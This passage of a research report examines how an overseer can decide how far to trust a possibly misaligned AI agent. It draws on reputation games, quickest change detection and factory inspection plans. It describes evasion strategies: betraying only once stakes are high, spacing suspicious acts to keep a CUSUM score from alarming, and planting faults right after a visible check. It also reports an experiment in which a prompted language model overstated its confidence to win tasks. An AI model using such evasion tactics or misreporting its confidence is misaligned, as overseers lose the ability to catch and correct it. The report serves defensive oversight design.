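| 0.8 | 25% | 21 |
| 0.9 | 11% | 44 |
| 0.99 | 1.0% | about 460 |
| 0.999 | 0.1% | about 4,600 |

Raising the stakes slowly makes the agent less useful. If useful work is proportional to the stakes, the agent in every row does only about a fifth of the work it could have done at full stakes over the same time, and the loss is just as large for an aligned agent as for a misaligned one. The last two rows show why a very patient agent is hard to expose. An agent that expects to stay in service for years, or that values gains equally whenever they come, will wait through almost any increase in stakes that a company would find worth making.

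### Starting small

*Starting Small and Commitment* (Watson, 1999) studies partners who are unsure of each other and jointly decide the stakes of their relationship. Good partners can cooperate no matter how pessimistic they are at first, as long as they can start with low stakes and raise them over time.

*Starting small in project choice* (Hua and Watson, 2022) analyses a version closer to oversight, in which a principal sets the stakes and only the agent knows how much it would gain from betrayal. In each period, the principal sets the stakes at a level between 0 and 1. If the agent cooperates at level 1, each side earns 1. If it betrays the principal, the relationship ends, the agent gains *x* and the principal loses *c*. At lower levels, these amounts shrink proportionally.

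In this model, an agent is good if permanent cooperation at the full level is worth more to it than a single betrayal, though it may still be tempted. With a discount factor of 0.905, permanent cooperation is worth about 10.5, so an agent with *x* = 8 is good and one with *x* = 12 is bad.

Because the agent also earns something by cooperating, the level has to grow more slowly than 1/δ to bring about an early betrayal. An agent is indifferent between betraying now and betraying one period later when the level grows by the factor

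(1 − 1/*x*) / δ

An agent with *x* = 30 is indifferent between betraying now and waiting when growth is 6.8% per period, while an agent with *x* = 11.5 is indifferent at 0.9%. The most tempted agents therefore betray first, and the principal must then slow the increases to get the rest to betray.

If *c* is larger than any bad agent's *x*, the principal prefers that every bad agent betray in the first period. An overseer who fears severe harm is in this position. If *c* is smaller than any bad agent's *x*, the principal prefers that they all wait until the level is at or near its maximum, because it profits from their work in the meantime.

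A plan under which all bad agents betray in the same period fails if the principal can revise it. If they all betrayed in the first period, the principal would know that any agent that had been honest was good, and would want to raise trust to the full level immediately. A bad agent that foresaw this would wait for the increase before betraying. If all bad agents were due to betray on a known later date, the principal would want to keep trust low just before that date.

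Hua and Watson therefore look for plans that the principal would never want to revise in these ways. In such a plan, the level starts low and rises gradually, and the bad agents betray over time, the most tempted first. When the periods are very short, all such plans are nearly identical. The equations in Hua and Watson then imply an opening level of

*q*<sup>1 + *rc*</sup>

where *q* is the probability that the agent is good, *r* is the discount rate, and *c* is the principal's loss, measured in periods of cooperation at the full level. With a discount rate of 10%, the opening levels are:

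| Credence that the agent is bad | *c* = 1 | *c* = 10 | *c* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 98% | 90% |
| 5% | 95% | 90% | 57% |
| 20% | 78% | 64% | 9% |
| 67% | 30% | 11% | 0.0006% |

More doubt also slows later growth. In one example with *c* = 1, a principal who thinks a third of agents are good starts at 30% and reaches the full level after about 83 periods. A principal who thinks only a fifth are good starts at 17% and takes about 149 periods.

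All of this assumes that the principal sees every betrayal and ends the relationship when it does. If an agent can plant a flaw that nobody notices, it can take a small gain now and still take a large one later. If the principal is likely to forgive small betrayals, it can learn something about the agent's type from them, but the agent has less reason to wait for higher stakes.

### Waiting for the important moment

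An overseer who knows that a misaligned agent may wait for a high-stakes task will trust it less on that task. This reduces the gain from waiting, so some agents should betray earlier. *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2020) tested whether people behave this way.

In each of 20 rounds, a sender told a receiver which of two states was true, and the receiver chose how far to rely on the message. The receiver then learned the truth. In the main version, the fifth round counted five times as much as any other. A fifth of the senders were computer programs that always told the truth, and the rest were people who earned more when the receiver was wrong.

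If every human sender told the truth for four rounds and lied in the fifth, receivers would learn to trust the early messages and doubt the fifth, so a sender would do better by lying earlier. In equilibrium, only about 14% of human senders wait until the fifth round to tell their first lie. In the experiment, about 28% did, and they earned more than other senders because receivers trusted them too much.

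Receivers knew that human senders lied half the time on average. Ettinger and Jehiel suggest that many receivers treated this as a constant rate. On that assumption, after four true messages, the fifth has only a 10% chance of being false. In equilibrium, the chance is 35%. The actual chance could have been as high as 53%, because 28% of human senders waited until the fifth round to lie.

Senders waited about as often when the fifth round counted ten times as much as the others, although in theory more should have waited. Telling receivers about the senders' motives made little difference the first two times people played, but they learned somewhat with more practice. The mistake most relevant to an overseer is that receivers were right about the average lie rate but applied it to the one round in which a lie was most profitable.

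### A small chance of a committed type

So far, the agent has built trust to exploit it later. In 1982, Kreps and Wilson, along with Milgrom and Roberts, showed that even a very small doubt about a player's type can change how everyone behaves for most of a long game. *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games* (Wolitzky, 2024) presents their argument with the example of a chain store that faces a series of possible competitors.

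Each competitor decides whether to enter the market. If one enters, the store can fight it, which costs both sides 1, or accommodate it, which gives the competitor 1 and the store nothing. The store does best if competitors stay out. If everyone knows that the store cares only about profit, it has no reason to fight the last competitor, since no one is left to deter. It therefore has no reason to fight the second-to-last either, and so on back to the first. Every competitor enters, and the store never fights.

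Now suppose there is a 1% chance that the store is of a committed type that always fights. A profit-seeking store would no longer accommodate the first competitor, because that would reveal its type and all the others would enter. Fighting would keep later competitors unsure of its type. Competitors expect the store to fight for this reason, so they stay out. In a game with 1,000 competitors, all but about the last seven stay out. If the chance of a committed type is one in a million, the number of exceptions rises only to about 20. This number depends on the initial probability of a committed type and on the competitors' payoffs, but not on the length of the game.

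Wolitzky notes that in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a fixed end, players cooperate until the last few rounds if there is a small chance that each is committed to answering cooperation with cooperation. A misaligned agent may likewise imitate an aligned one for most of its service. If it knows when it will be retired, it has the least reason to keep imitating just before that date, so an overseer should either keep the date uncertain or check more closely as the date approaches.

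An overseer can also build a reputation for following its own checking rule, even when the rule already deters violations. If agents think there is a small chance that the overseer always follows its rule, an overseer who would rather skip the checks has a reason to carry them out. The overseer can build this reputation only if each new agent can learn how earlier ones were checked.

Reputations tend to fade when others see behaviour only imperfectly. Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 0.1% chance that a long-serving agent is misaligned, and then finds a flaw that a misaligned agent is ten times as likely to produce as an aligned one. The probability of misalignment rises only to about 1%, so the overseer will probably treat the flaw as an honest mistake. An occasional betrayal therefore does little damage to a very good reputation. Wolitzky describes a general result of this kind, in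 which the betrayals may be rare but never stop, and eventually use up the reputation.

### When the agent's type can change

The agent's type is fixed in these models, but it can change in *Public trust and government betrayal* (Phelan, 2006). There, the agent is a government that is either trustworthy and always taxes at a moderate rate, or opportunistic and can also confiscate everything that households produce. In each period, there is a small chance that the government switches type, and households cannot see this happen.

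If types never changed, a patient opportunistic government would never confiscate, because doing so would permanently reveal its type and households would stop producing. Phelan proves that this no longer holds if there is any chance, however small, that the government's type changes. Households then know that a government that confiscated may since have become trustworthy, so they eventually trust it again. Confiscating becomes worthwhile because the government can regain its reputation.

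Suppose households are willing to produce if the chance of confiscation is at most 20%, and each type of government has a 1% chance per period of turning into the other. Just after a confiscation, households are 99% sure that the government is opportunistic. If such a government were certain to confiscate again, one period of restraint would restore almost complete trust, so it would do better to hold back. If it were certain to hold back, households would trust it completely, so it would do better to confiscate. It therefore randomises between confiscating and holding back. Each period without a confiscation makes households a little more confident, and more of them produce.

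| Periods since the last confiscation | Credence that the government is opportunistic | Chance that an opportunistic government confiscates | Overall chance of confiscation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 89% | 22% | 20% |
| 10 | 63% | 32% | 20% |
| 13 | 28% | 71% | 20% |
| 14 | 11% | 100% | 11% |
| 15 or more | 1% | 100% | 1% |

Betrayal is therefore erratic, and trust returns gradually. Often it doesn't return, because a government goes all 14 periods without another confiscation only about 4% of the time. A government that betrayed households recently is more likely to do so again than one with a long clean record, but only because a government with a long clean record is very probably trustworthy. An opportunistic government with the same record would certainly confiscate.

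An AI agent's type could change if its developer retrains it or replaces the underlying model, perhaps without telling the company that uses it. The agent's record, good or bad, is then weaker evidence about how the current agent will behave. If the company responds by forgiving betrayals after enough good behaviour, a misaligned agent can betray it repeatedly. But a company that never forgives, and can't tell when the agent has changed, also rejects that agent's successors, including aligned ones.

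### When every type gains from betrayal

*Trust and betrayals* (Pei, 2021) removes the trustworthy type. A long-lived seller faces a series of buyers, and every type of seller gains from cheating a buyer who trusts it. Types differ only in how much they gain. This amount is fixed, and only the seller knows it.

Suppose cheating is worth 1 to either type of seller, while honest work is worth 0.8 to one type and 0.4 to the other. Buyers see the outcome of every past sale and trust the seller if they expect honest work at least 75% of the time. In the equilibrium that is best for a very patient seller, the first type earns an average of 0.8 per sale, the same as if it were always honest. The second earns about 0.52, more than the 0.4 it would get by always being honest. It gains because buyers can't be sure which type they face, and the less tempted type's honest work keeps them willing to trust.

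Both types sometimes cheat and then rebuild their reputations. Buyers think the seller is more likely to be the less tempted type after honest work, and less likely after cheating. In the equilibrium Pei constructs, if a seller cheats too often, buyers stop learning about its type and permanently trust it less. Neither type behaves the same way every time, or even randomises at every sale.

Phelan's government loses almost all trust after one betrayal and regains it because its type may have changed. Pei's seller keeps the same type, but one betrayal need not reveal it, because both types sometimes cheat. Trust can therefore exist even if the overseer is sure that no available agent is fully aligned. However, the buyers in this example tolerate cheating in up to a quarter of sales. An overseer might accept that rate for minor shortcuts in routine work, but not for security holes. Pei's results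 also describe the seller's best outcomes, and the same game has equilibria with much less trust.

### The Confidence Game

An agent can also influence how much work it gets by what it reports about its chances of success. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models an AI agent that reports high or low confidence to a user, who then either pays the agent to do a task or does it herself.

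In the main example, a completed task is worth 1 to the user. If she does it herself, she always succeeds, but the effort takes away 0.5, which leaves her with 0.5. If she delegates it, she pays a fee of 0.1. The agent succeeds on an easy task 85% of the time and on a hard one 15% of the time, so delegating is worth 0.75 on average for an easy task and 0.05 for a hard one. A user who knew the difficulty would delegate only the easy tasks.

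The agent knows how difficult a task is, but the user does not. An honest agent always reports the difficulty truthfully. A strategic agent wants only to collect fees, which it earns whether or not it succeeds. Agents also differ in ability, and an able agent finds more of its tasks easy. The user is therefore learning about both the agent's honesty and its ability, but if she doesn't delegate a task, she doesn't see whether the agent would have succeeded.

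Arghal and colleagues solve the game for two rounds and prove that a strategic agent never reports honestly in equilibrium when its reports affect its pay. If the user expected honest reports, she would blame bad luck for a failure after a high-confidence report, since 15% of easy tasks fail. Her trust would let a strategic agent with a hard task claim high confidence, collect the fee and keep its reputation for honesty.

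How often a strategic agent bluffs depends on what a failure would cost it:

- If its reputation is strong enough to survive a failure, it claims high confidence on every hard task.
- If a failure would cost it the next fee but a success would not, it bluffs on every hard task when it puts more than about 46% of its weight on the current round. A more patient agent bluffs only some of the time.
- If the user would lose trust after delegating on a high report, whatever the result, the agent always bluffs only when the current fee matters more to it than the next one.

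In the second case, if an already patient agent becomes more patient, the user forgives failures more often in equilibrium, but the agent does not bluff less.

An agent may also hide its confidence on an easy task. It can do this in equilibrium only if the user thinks that fewer than half of agents are honest, because honest agents make high reported confidence a sign of an easy task. Even then, the agent also bluffs by reporting high confidence on some hard tasks. An agent that expects to fail has a separate reason to report low confidence, because the user then does the task herself and never sees the failure. An agent's good record can therefore be partly due to talking the user out of delegating tasks it expected to fail.

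Bluffing can make delegation useless even for easy tasks. Suppose half of the agents are honest and the strategic ones always claim high confidence. If 80% of tasks are easy, a task reported with high confidence has a 77% chance of success, and the user still delegates. If only 20% are easy, the chance is 38%, and she does every task herself, including the easy ones she would have delegated to an agent she knew was honest.

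### How a language model played it

Arghal and colleagues put OpenAI's language model gpt-oss-120b in the agent's position. They told the model its true chance of success on each task, so a misleading report could not come from misjudging its own ability. They varied the user's beliefs about the agent's honesty and ability, and how much the current round counted, and collected 3,999 valid reports across 100 combinations.

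The model claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks that it had been told it would probably fail. It also did so on 98% of the easy tasks, so almost all its misreports were overstatements. Where the theory predicts that a strategic agent will always bluff, the model bluffed about 72% of the time. It estimated only a 68% chance that the user would delegate after a report of high confidence in cases where she was certain to, and it expected a failure to harm its reputation even where it would not. The model still chose the report that its own estimates favoured 95% of the time.

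A second experiment used real multiple-choice mathematics questions, and the model had to judge its own chance of success. The same questions appeared with and without the game:

| | Asked plainly | Asked in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 82% | 86% |
| Correct answers | 73% | 67% |
| Extra confidence on correct answers compared with wrong ones | 29 points | 14 points |
| Correct answers when confidence was at least 90% | 87% | 74% |

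The model was already overconfident, and the game doubled the gap between its confidence and its accuracy. Its reports also became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. Arghal and colleagues could not establish why its accuracy fell.

They then calculated how much the bluffing in the first experiment would reduce a user's gains over two rounds. A user who believed every report would lose 68% of the gains possible from delegating to an honest agent. About 71% of this loss occurs because bluffing removes information from the reports, so even a user who knew exactly how often the agent bluffed would lose about 48% of the possible gains. If every agent were strategic, a trusting user would do better never to delegate unless at least 64% of agents were able. Even if all were able, she would lose 36% of the possible gains.

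The prompt told the model that it was strategic, that its reports did not have to be true, and that it should maximise its payoff. These figures therefore show how the model acts on an incentive when instructed to, not how often language models bluff in ordinary use or whether the model would adopt such an aim by itself. The results also varied with the wording of the prompt. Across the versions that Arghal and colleagues analysed, the model bluffed on 56% to 86% of hard tasks, and a trusting user lost 68% to 85% of the possible gains.

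The experiment tested only one model, and a mathematical rule stood in for the user. Arghal and colleagues measured only the first round, in which the model bluffed less than the theory predicts. For the second round, they assumed that a strategic agent always bluffs, as the theory predicts, and about two-thirds of the trusting user's calculated loss comes from that round.

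## When should an overseer switch between a cautious mode and a useful one?

Both aligned agents and misaligned agents waiting for higher stakes build good records. Before each task, the overseer has to decide how much freedom to allow the agent, given its record. A macro-protocol can base that decision on the overseer's credence that the agent is aligned, or on a count of good and bad results. AI researchers have begun to test switching between cautious and useful modes, but most of the theory comes from statistics and factory inspection.

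### The credence at which the useful mode pays

Suppose the software company assigns its coding agent work in blocks of one day. Compared with the cautious mode, the useful mode gains *B* on a block if the agent is aligned and loses *L* if it is misaligned. If the company's credence that the agent is misaligned is *c*, the useful mode is better when

(1 − *c*)*B* − *cL* > 0, or *c* < *B* / (*B* + *L*)

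With *B* = 1 and *L* = 99, the threshold is 1%. It would be 10% if *L* were 9 and 0.1% if *L* were 999. The threshold depends only on the ratio of *L* to *B*, so the company needs to judge how many good days one bad day would cancel out. *L* is an average over blocks, so an agent that does 990 worth of harm on one day in ten, and neither good nor harm on the rest, also has an *L* of 99.

Suppose the company starts with a credence of 0.5% that the agent is misaligned and therefore uses the useful mode. Reviewers sometimes find something suspicious, such as a change that disables a security check for no clear reason. The company estimates that this happens in 2% of blocks if the agent is misaligned and in 0.5% if it is aligned. One such event has a likelihood ratio of 4, so it raises the odds from 0.00503 to 0.0201 and the credence to about 2%, and the company switches to the cautious mode.

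A clean block has a likelihood ratio of 0.98/0.995, or about 0.985, so it lowers the odds by only 1.5%. The credence falls below 1% again after *n* clean blocks, where

0.0201 × 0.985<sup>*n*</sup> < 1/99

The smallest such *n* is 46.

| Suspicious events in a row | Credence | Clean blocks needed to return below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 0 |
| 1 | 2.0% | 46 |
| 2 | 7.4% | 137 |
| 3 | 24% | 228 |

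The order of the evidence does not affect the final credence, but if the agent had completed 46 clean blocks before its first event, the company would have stayed in the useful mode.

These results depend heavily on estimates that the company can hardly check, because it may never have seen a misaligned agent. If such an agent produced suspicious events in 1% of blocks instead of 2%, the first event would raise the credence to just under 1%, and the company would not switch at all.

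### The conflict between safety and learning

The 46 clean blocks count as evidence only if a misaligned agent would keep producing suspicious events in the cautious mode. It has little reason to do so, because engineers read every line in that mode and an attempt would probably fail. If it behaves exactly like an aligned agent there, the credence stays at 2% however long the company waits.

A company that followed the 1% threshold would then never return to the useful mode. An aligned agent has a 21% chance of a suspicious event in its first 46 blocks, so about a fifth of aligned agents would be stuck in the cautious mode permanently because of an accident.

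The threshold also treats each block as if it were the last. Suppose that *N* blocks remain and that a misaligned agent would strike on the first one in the useful mode, in a way the company would notice. The company would lose *L* once and then keep the agent in the cautious mode. If nothing happened, it would know that the agent was aligned and gain *B* on all *N* blocks. Trying the useful mode is then worthwhile when

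*c* < *NB* / (*NB* + *L*)

The threshold is still 1% with one block left, but it rises to 9% with ten and 50% with 100. The chance to learn the agent's type can therefore justify a trial at a credence far above the one-step threshold. This argument fails if the agent would wait, because a quiet first block would then reveal nothing about its type. It also fails if the company could not recover from the loss, as with a single catastrophic act.

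*Quickest Change Detection Approach to Optimal Control in Markov Decision Processes* (2016) describes a similar problem, in which a controller must detect when a system has changed. Each way of running the system has an information number, which measures how differently the system behaves before and after the change. The larger the number, the sooner the controller can detect the change. If an agent misbehaves only when it has freedom, the overseer's cautious mode has an information number close to zero.

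The overseer can reduce the conflict by hiding which mode it is using. If the agent submits its changes the same way in both modes and cannot tell whether engineers will read all of them or a tenth, it has to behave the same way in both. Clean blocks under full review then count as evidence again. This works for differences in checking but not for restrictions the agent can see, such as working on an isolated copy of the code.

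### False alarms and slow detection

Because retraining can change an agent's type, an overseer in the useful mode also has to watch for a change for the worse. A company that switches after every suspicious event will often restrict an aligned agent for nothing. It could wait for a second event within 50 blocks of the first:

| Rule for leaving the useful mode | Average blocks before a false alarm | Average blocks before the rule catches a misaligned agent |
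|---|---|---|
| One event | 200 | 50 |
| Two events within 50 blocks | about 1,100 | about 129 |

If the company requires 46 clean blocks in a row before it returns to the useful mode, it loses about 52 blocks of useful work on average after a false alarm, because some aligned agents have another accident and the count restarts. The 79 extra blocks with a misaligned agent do as much harm as losing about 7,800 blocks of useful work. Waiting for a second event therefore makes sense only when the company is almost sure the agent is aligned.

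Statisticians call the general problem quickest change detection. The standard method, the cumulative sum or CUSUM, keeps a running score. After each observation, the overseer adds the logarithm of the likelihood ratio and resets the score to zero if it has gone negative. An alarm sounds when the score reaches a set threshold. In the example, a suspicious event adds 1.39 and a clean block subtracts 0.015. With a threshold of 2, two events about 50 blocks apart are enough to trigger the alarm.

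CUSUM requires no estimate of when a change is likely. In 1971 the statistician Gary Lorden judged detectors by their worst-case average delay, comparing only those whose false alarms are at least a given time apart on average, as *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a survey of his work, explains. CUSUM is exactly optimal by that standard, though *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) calls the standard pessimistic because it assumes the least favourable observations before the change.

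When false alarms are rare, even the best detector has an average delay of roughly ln(*γ*)/*D*, where *γ* is the average time between false alarms and *D* is the average amount that each observation after the change adds to the log-likelihood ratio. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds about 2.3/*D* to the delay. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies this theory to detecting when a language model starts to make things up. It estimates *D* at about 3.5 per token (a word or word fragment), so the extra delay would be less than one token. In the software example, *D* is only 0.013, so the extra delay would be about 180 blocks. An overseer with such weak evidence would gain more from improving the evidence than from adjusting the alarm level.

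This theory assumes that the agent's behaviour follows a fixed pattern after the change. An agent that knew the scoring rule and could time its suspicious acts could space them 93 blocks apart. The score would return to zero after each one, so the alarm would never sound, even though the agent would be committing these acts at twice the honest rate.

### A rule that needs no credence

In 1943, the statistician Harold Dodge published an inspection plan for factories that make a continuous stream of items. Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, describes its two steps:

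1. Check every item until *i* items in a row are good.
2. Then check only a fraction 1/*k* of the items, chosen at random. When a check finds a faulty item, return to step 1.

The inspector replaces every faulty item found with a good one. For the software company, the items are code changes, step 1 is the cautious mode and step 2 is the useful mode. The plan is a macro-protocol whose only inputs are the check results, so the company does not need to estimate a credence or decide whether a fault was planted or accidental.

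Dodge calculated the largest average share of faulty items that could get through, assuming the factory was in "statistical control". *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control* (Derman, Johns and Lieberman, 1959) defines this as every item having the same probability of being faulty, independently of the others. A machine may behave this way, but a misaligned agent that knows which step is in force has no reason to.

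Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that the plan still guarantees a limit without that assumption, although a higher one. The limit follows from considering what the worst possible producer would do. During full checking, a faulty item gains the producer nothing, because the inspector finds it and starts the count again. The producer therefore delivers *i* good items as quickly as possible. It then delivers only faulty ones until a check finds one. Each has a 1/*k* chance of being checked, so on average the inspector finds the *k*th, and the *k* − 1 before it get through. The whole cycle takes *k* + *i* items, so the share of faulty items that get through is

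(*k* − 1) / (*k* + *i*)

No other behaviour can do better for the producer in the long run. Each faulty item in step 2 is *k* − 1 times as likely to get through as to be found, so the producer gets at most *k* − 1 faults through, on average, for each one the inspector finds. Each fault found then forces at least *i* more items through full checking. Mixing in good items during step 2 only lengthens the cycle.

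With *k* = 10 and *i* = 90, the limit is 9/100, or 9%. With *i* = 890, it is 9/900, or 1%. An overseer who checks a smaller share of items in step 2 needs a longer run of good ones first to guarantee the same limit. For a 1% limit, the run must be 98 items if the overseer checks half the items in step 2, 890 if they check a tenth, and 9,800 if they check a hundredth.

Long runs are a problem for honest agents that make mistakes:

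| | *i* = 90 | *i* = 890 |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case share of faulty changes that get through | 9% | 1% |
| Highest share if the fault rate is constant | 1.2% | 0.12% |
| Share of changes checked if the agent errs on 0.1% of them | 11% | 21% |
| Share of changes checked if the agent errs on 1% of them | 22% | 99.9% |

*In each column, the company checks a tenth of changes in step 2.*

An agent that errs on 1% of changes almost never produces 890 good ones in a row, so under the stricter plan it spends almost no time in the useful mode. A strong guarantee is practical for the company only if honest faults are rare.

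The difference between 9% and 1.2% is also the benefit of hiding the mode. If the company hides which step is in force and gives each change to a fresh copy of the agent, as in the tests with imperfect recall, every copy has to plant faults with the same probability. The agent is then in statistical control whatever its aims, and Dodge's lower limit applies.

### How to draw the checks

Hryniewicz lists three ways to choose the items in step 2. The inspector can check each item with probability 1/*k*, pick one at random from every batch of *k*, or check every *k*th item. All three serve well for a machine, but they differ greatly if the agent can see which of its changes engineers have checked. The limits below are for *k* = 10 and *i* = 90:

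| How the company picks changes to check | Worst-case share of faulty changes that get through |
|---|---|
| Each change with probability 1/10 | 9% |
| One at random from each batch of ten | 45% |
| Every tenth change | 90% |

When the company checks one change in each batch of ten, the agent can behave well until the check and then plant faults in the rest of the batch. On average, 4.5 changes come after the check, and the company never finds a fault. The agent stays unsure whether each change will be checked only if the company decides independently for each one.

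Even then, the limit is a long-run average. With *k* = 10, an agent that starts planting faults gets nine through on average before a check finds one, but it has about a 5% chance of getting 29 or more through. *A Sequential Inspection Plan for Quality Control* (Girshick, 1954) warns that when the inspector checks very few items, "the long run may be very long indeed". The limit also counts all faults equally, however serious, so it suits diffuse harm better than concentrated harm.

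### Checks that miss faults

Lieberman's limit assumes that reviewers find every fault in the changes they read. If they find only 60%, an agent that plants a fault in every change keeps the company in step 1 almost permanently, but 40% of its faults still get through. Raising *i* does not help, because the plan has nothing stricter than full checking. Girshick notes that full inspection is often careless because there is so much of it, so the miss rate may be highest in the cautious mode. Barnes, Hood and Giannini, in *Analytical distributions and statistics for managing import pathway risk*, extend Dodge's results to imperfect checks, for use in Australian border inspection.

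The overseer therefore needs a third option, which is to stop using the agent. The American military standard MIL-STD-105D, which switched between normal, tightened and reduced inspection of batches, had a rule for stopping. According to Brown and Rutemiller's *An Analysis of the Long Range Operating Characteristics*, inspectors switched to tightened inspection after rejecting two of any five consecutive batches, and returned to normal after accepting five in a row. If tightened inspection lasted for ten batches, they had to stop sampling.

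Critics complained that the standard was too severe on suppliers with acceptable quality. One plan that Brown and Rutemiller analysed rejected about 17% of batches from a supplier exactly at the acceptable level. They proposed simpler switching rules that accepted more good batches and about as many bad ones.

### Forgiving a fault

According to Hryniewicz, the weakest point of Dodge's plan is that a single fault brings back full checking, which disrupts the inspectors' work. In 1951, Dodge and Mary Torrey published a less strict version. After a first fault, the inspector keeps checking a fraction 1/*k* of the items and returns to full checking only if another fault turns up soon, usually within the next *i* checked items.

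A misaligned agent can exploit this by planting faults until the company has found two, which gets 2(*k* − 1) faults through in a cycle of 2*k* + *i* changes. With *k* = 10 and *i* = 90, the limit rises from 9% to 16%. The company could restore the 9% limit by requiring 180 good changes in a row instead of 90. An aligned agent would then be forgiven one honest mistake but face a longer period of full checking at the start.

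Girshick's own plan, which he designed for clerks punching data cards at the US Census Bureau, allows more mistakes before it reacts. The inspector checks one random card from each group of 20 until 16 are faulty. If that takes at least 400 checks, the inspector starts again. If it takes fewer, the inspector first checks every card in the next few groups, one group for each check short of 400. On average, at most 3.8% of cards can be faulty after inspection, whether or not the clerks' error rate is stable. But this plan draws one item from each group, so it would have the same weakness against an agent that sees when a check has happened.

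Other versions have more than two levels of checking. Suppose the company checks every change at first, then a tenth, then a hundredth. It moves down a level after 90 good checked changes in a row and returns to full checking whenever it finds a fault. An agent that waits for the lowest level gets 99 faults through on average, but first has to deliver 90 good changes under full checking and about 900 at the middle level. In the worst case, undetected faults make up 99/1,090 of all changes, or 9.1%, almost the same as with two levels. If an agent never makes a mistake, the company eventually checks only 1% of its changes, compared with 10% under two levels, but an agent that waits to introduce faults can get more of them through in a single burst.

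### How an inspected party responds

Lieberman's limit describes a producer who wants to get as many faults through as possible. White (1965), in *Markovian Decision Models for the Evaluation of a Large Class*, used linear programming to calculate such limits for a family of plans, with Nature as the player who decides when to submit faulty items. Hryniewicz calls this player an omniscient "evil demon" and reports that critics have often called the resulting limit unrealistic. That objection is reasonable for a machine that wears out, but an untrusted agent might act much like the demon.

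Many inspected parties only want to save effort. *Designing Biosecurity Inspection Regimes to Account for Stakeholder Incentives* (Rossiter and Hester, 2017) models importers who choose how thoroughly to clean their goods under Dodge's plan and two variants. *An analytical framework for the design and analysis of continuous sampling plans*, from the Australian agricultural research bureau ABARES, describes a scheme of this kind in use at the country's border. In Rossiter and Hester's simulations, an importer who faced rare checks in step 2 cleaned carefully during full checking and then cut its effort, often to zero. This importer means no harm but follows the same pattern of behaviour as the worst possible producer.

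In their main case, the regulator did best with the strictest rule they tried, which checked half of consignments after 14 clean ones in a row. Checking every consignment was better than any of the rules when an undetected pest would cost at least about 48 times as much as an inspection. Lieberman's formula helps explain why, since with *k* = 2 and *i* = 14, as many as one consignment in 16 could be contaminated. Guaranteeing at most 1% contamination would require much longer clean runs, which the simulations did not include.

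The importer cheated less when it could cheaply buy equipment that made every consignment cleaner, because it then relied less on effort it could stop making once checks became rare.

It also matters which results count towards the record. The Department of Agriculture's *82-2026* (2026), an Australian notice to importers, announced that for several animal products, only inspection results would count towards a lower inspection rate, and passing document checks no longer would. An overseer of AI could likewise exclude from the record any tasks on which a misaligned agent would gain nothing by misbehaving.

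### Credence or counting?

The two approaches require different things and promise different things:

| | Switching on credence | Dodge's plan |
|---|---|---|
| What the overseer must know | Its starting credence, how likely each type is to produce each observation, and *B* and *L* | How often reviewers miss faults |
| Evidence it can use | Anything with a known likelihood ratio | Only the faults that checks find |
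| What it offers | The best average result, if the estimates are right | A limit on the share of faults that get through |
| If a misaligned agent behaves unexpectedly | The credence may be badly wrong | The limit still holds |

Rossiter and Hester accept that rules based on Bayes' rule might do better in theory, but they expect inspectors to find them hard to apply and importers to find them hard to understand. Software could do the calculations for an overseer of AI. Estimating the likelihood ratios is harder, because a misaligned agent can change its behaviour to make them wrong.

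Dodge's plan still requires a judgment about the agent, but it makes errors in that judgment less harmful. Suppose the company gains 1 from every good change it does not have to check and loses 99 from every fault that gets through. If it checks a tenth of changes and never switches modes, a misaligned agent can plant a fault in every change, and the company loses an average of 89.1 per change. With an aligned agent that makes no mistakes, it gains an average of 0.9. The company should therefore expect a net gain only if it thinks the probability that the agent is misaligned is below 1%.

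With Dodge's plan and *i* = 90, the largest average loss falls to 8.9 per change, and the plan is worthwhile at any credence in misalignment below about 9%. With *i* = 890, the largest loss is 0.99, and the plan is worthwhile at any credence below about 48%. The company then needs only a rough idea of how likely misalignment is. These figures ignore the initial period of full checking and assume perfect reviewers.

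An overseer can also combine the two approaches by following Dodge's plan and using its credence only to add checks. If a tip or a strange log entry raises the credence above the threshold, the company returns to full checking even though no check has found a fault. A wrong estimate may waste reviewers' time, but Lieberman's limit still holds because extra checks can only reduce the number of faults that get through.

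## Has adaptive or randomised scrutiny worked where it has been tried?

Lieberman's limit gives the most harm that a producer could do under Dodge's plan, but real producers may behave quite differently. Most of the evidence on how firms respond to record-based scrutiny comes from pollution control. *Implementing Environmental Regulation* (Heyes, 2000) reports that the authorities in Connecticut knew of about 800 violations in an average year but imposed penalties in only 21 cases, averaging $221. The research began with the question of why American firms nonetheless appeared to comply most of the time.

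The records may explain part of the puzzle, because regulators usually list a firm as compliant unless they have shown otherwise. A 1979 report by the US General Accounting Office estimated that only 3% of the sources listed as fully compliant with air pollution limits really were.

### Harrington's model

Harrington (1988), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, explained compliance without relying on large fines. The regulator divides firms into a lightly inspected group and a heavily inspected one. A firm that fails an inspection in the light group moves to the heavy group, and a firm that passes one in the heavy group has some chance of moving back. A violation can therefore lead to heavier inspection later as well as a fine.

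The following numbers come from a laboratory test of the model:

| | Light group | Heavy group |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an inspection in each period | 20% | 50% |
| Fine for a violation | 50 | 300 |
| Effect of an inspection on the firm's group | a violation moves it to the heavy group | compliance moves it back with probability 90% |

Suppose that complying costs a firm 200 per period and that the firm has a discount factor of 0.9. In the heavy group the expected fine is 0.5 × 300 = 150, so a firm that considered only the current period would violate and save 50. But complying also gives it a 0.5 × 0.9 = 45% chance of returning to the light group. If the firm violates in the light group and complies in the heavy one, its expected future costs are about 599 starting from the light group and 877 starting from the heavy one, a difference of 278. The chance of returning is therefore worth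 0.9 × 0.45 × 278, or about 112, which is more than the 50 it would save by violating.

Under this rule, a firm in the heavy group will comply at a cost of up to 352.5. That is more than twice the expected fine and higher than the fine itself, so inspecting every firm in every period, without the two groups, would deter less. If a passed inspection led to release only 10% of the time, the maximum would fall to 172.5, and the firm in the example would violate.

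Economists call this effect leverage. It works only part of the time, because the expected fine in the light group is just 10 and the firm violates whenever it is there. The firm complies only in the heavy group, where it spends about 31% of its time. If the light group were an AI agent's useful mode and the heavy group its cautious mode, the agent would behave well only in the mode where it could do the least damage.

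### A cheaper rule and an objection

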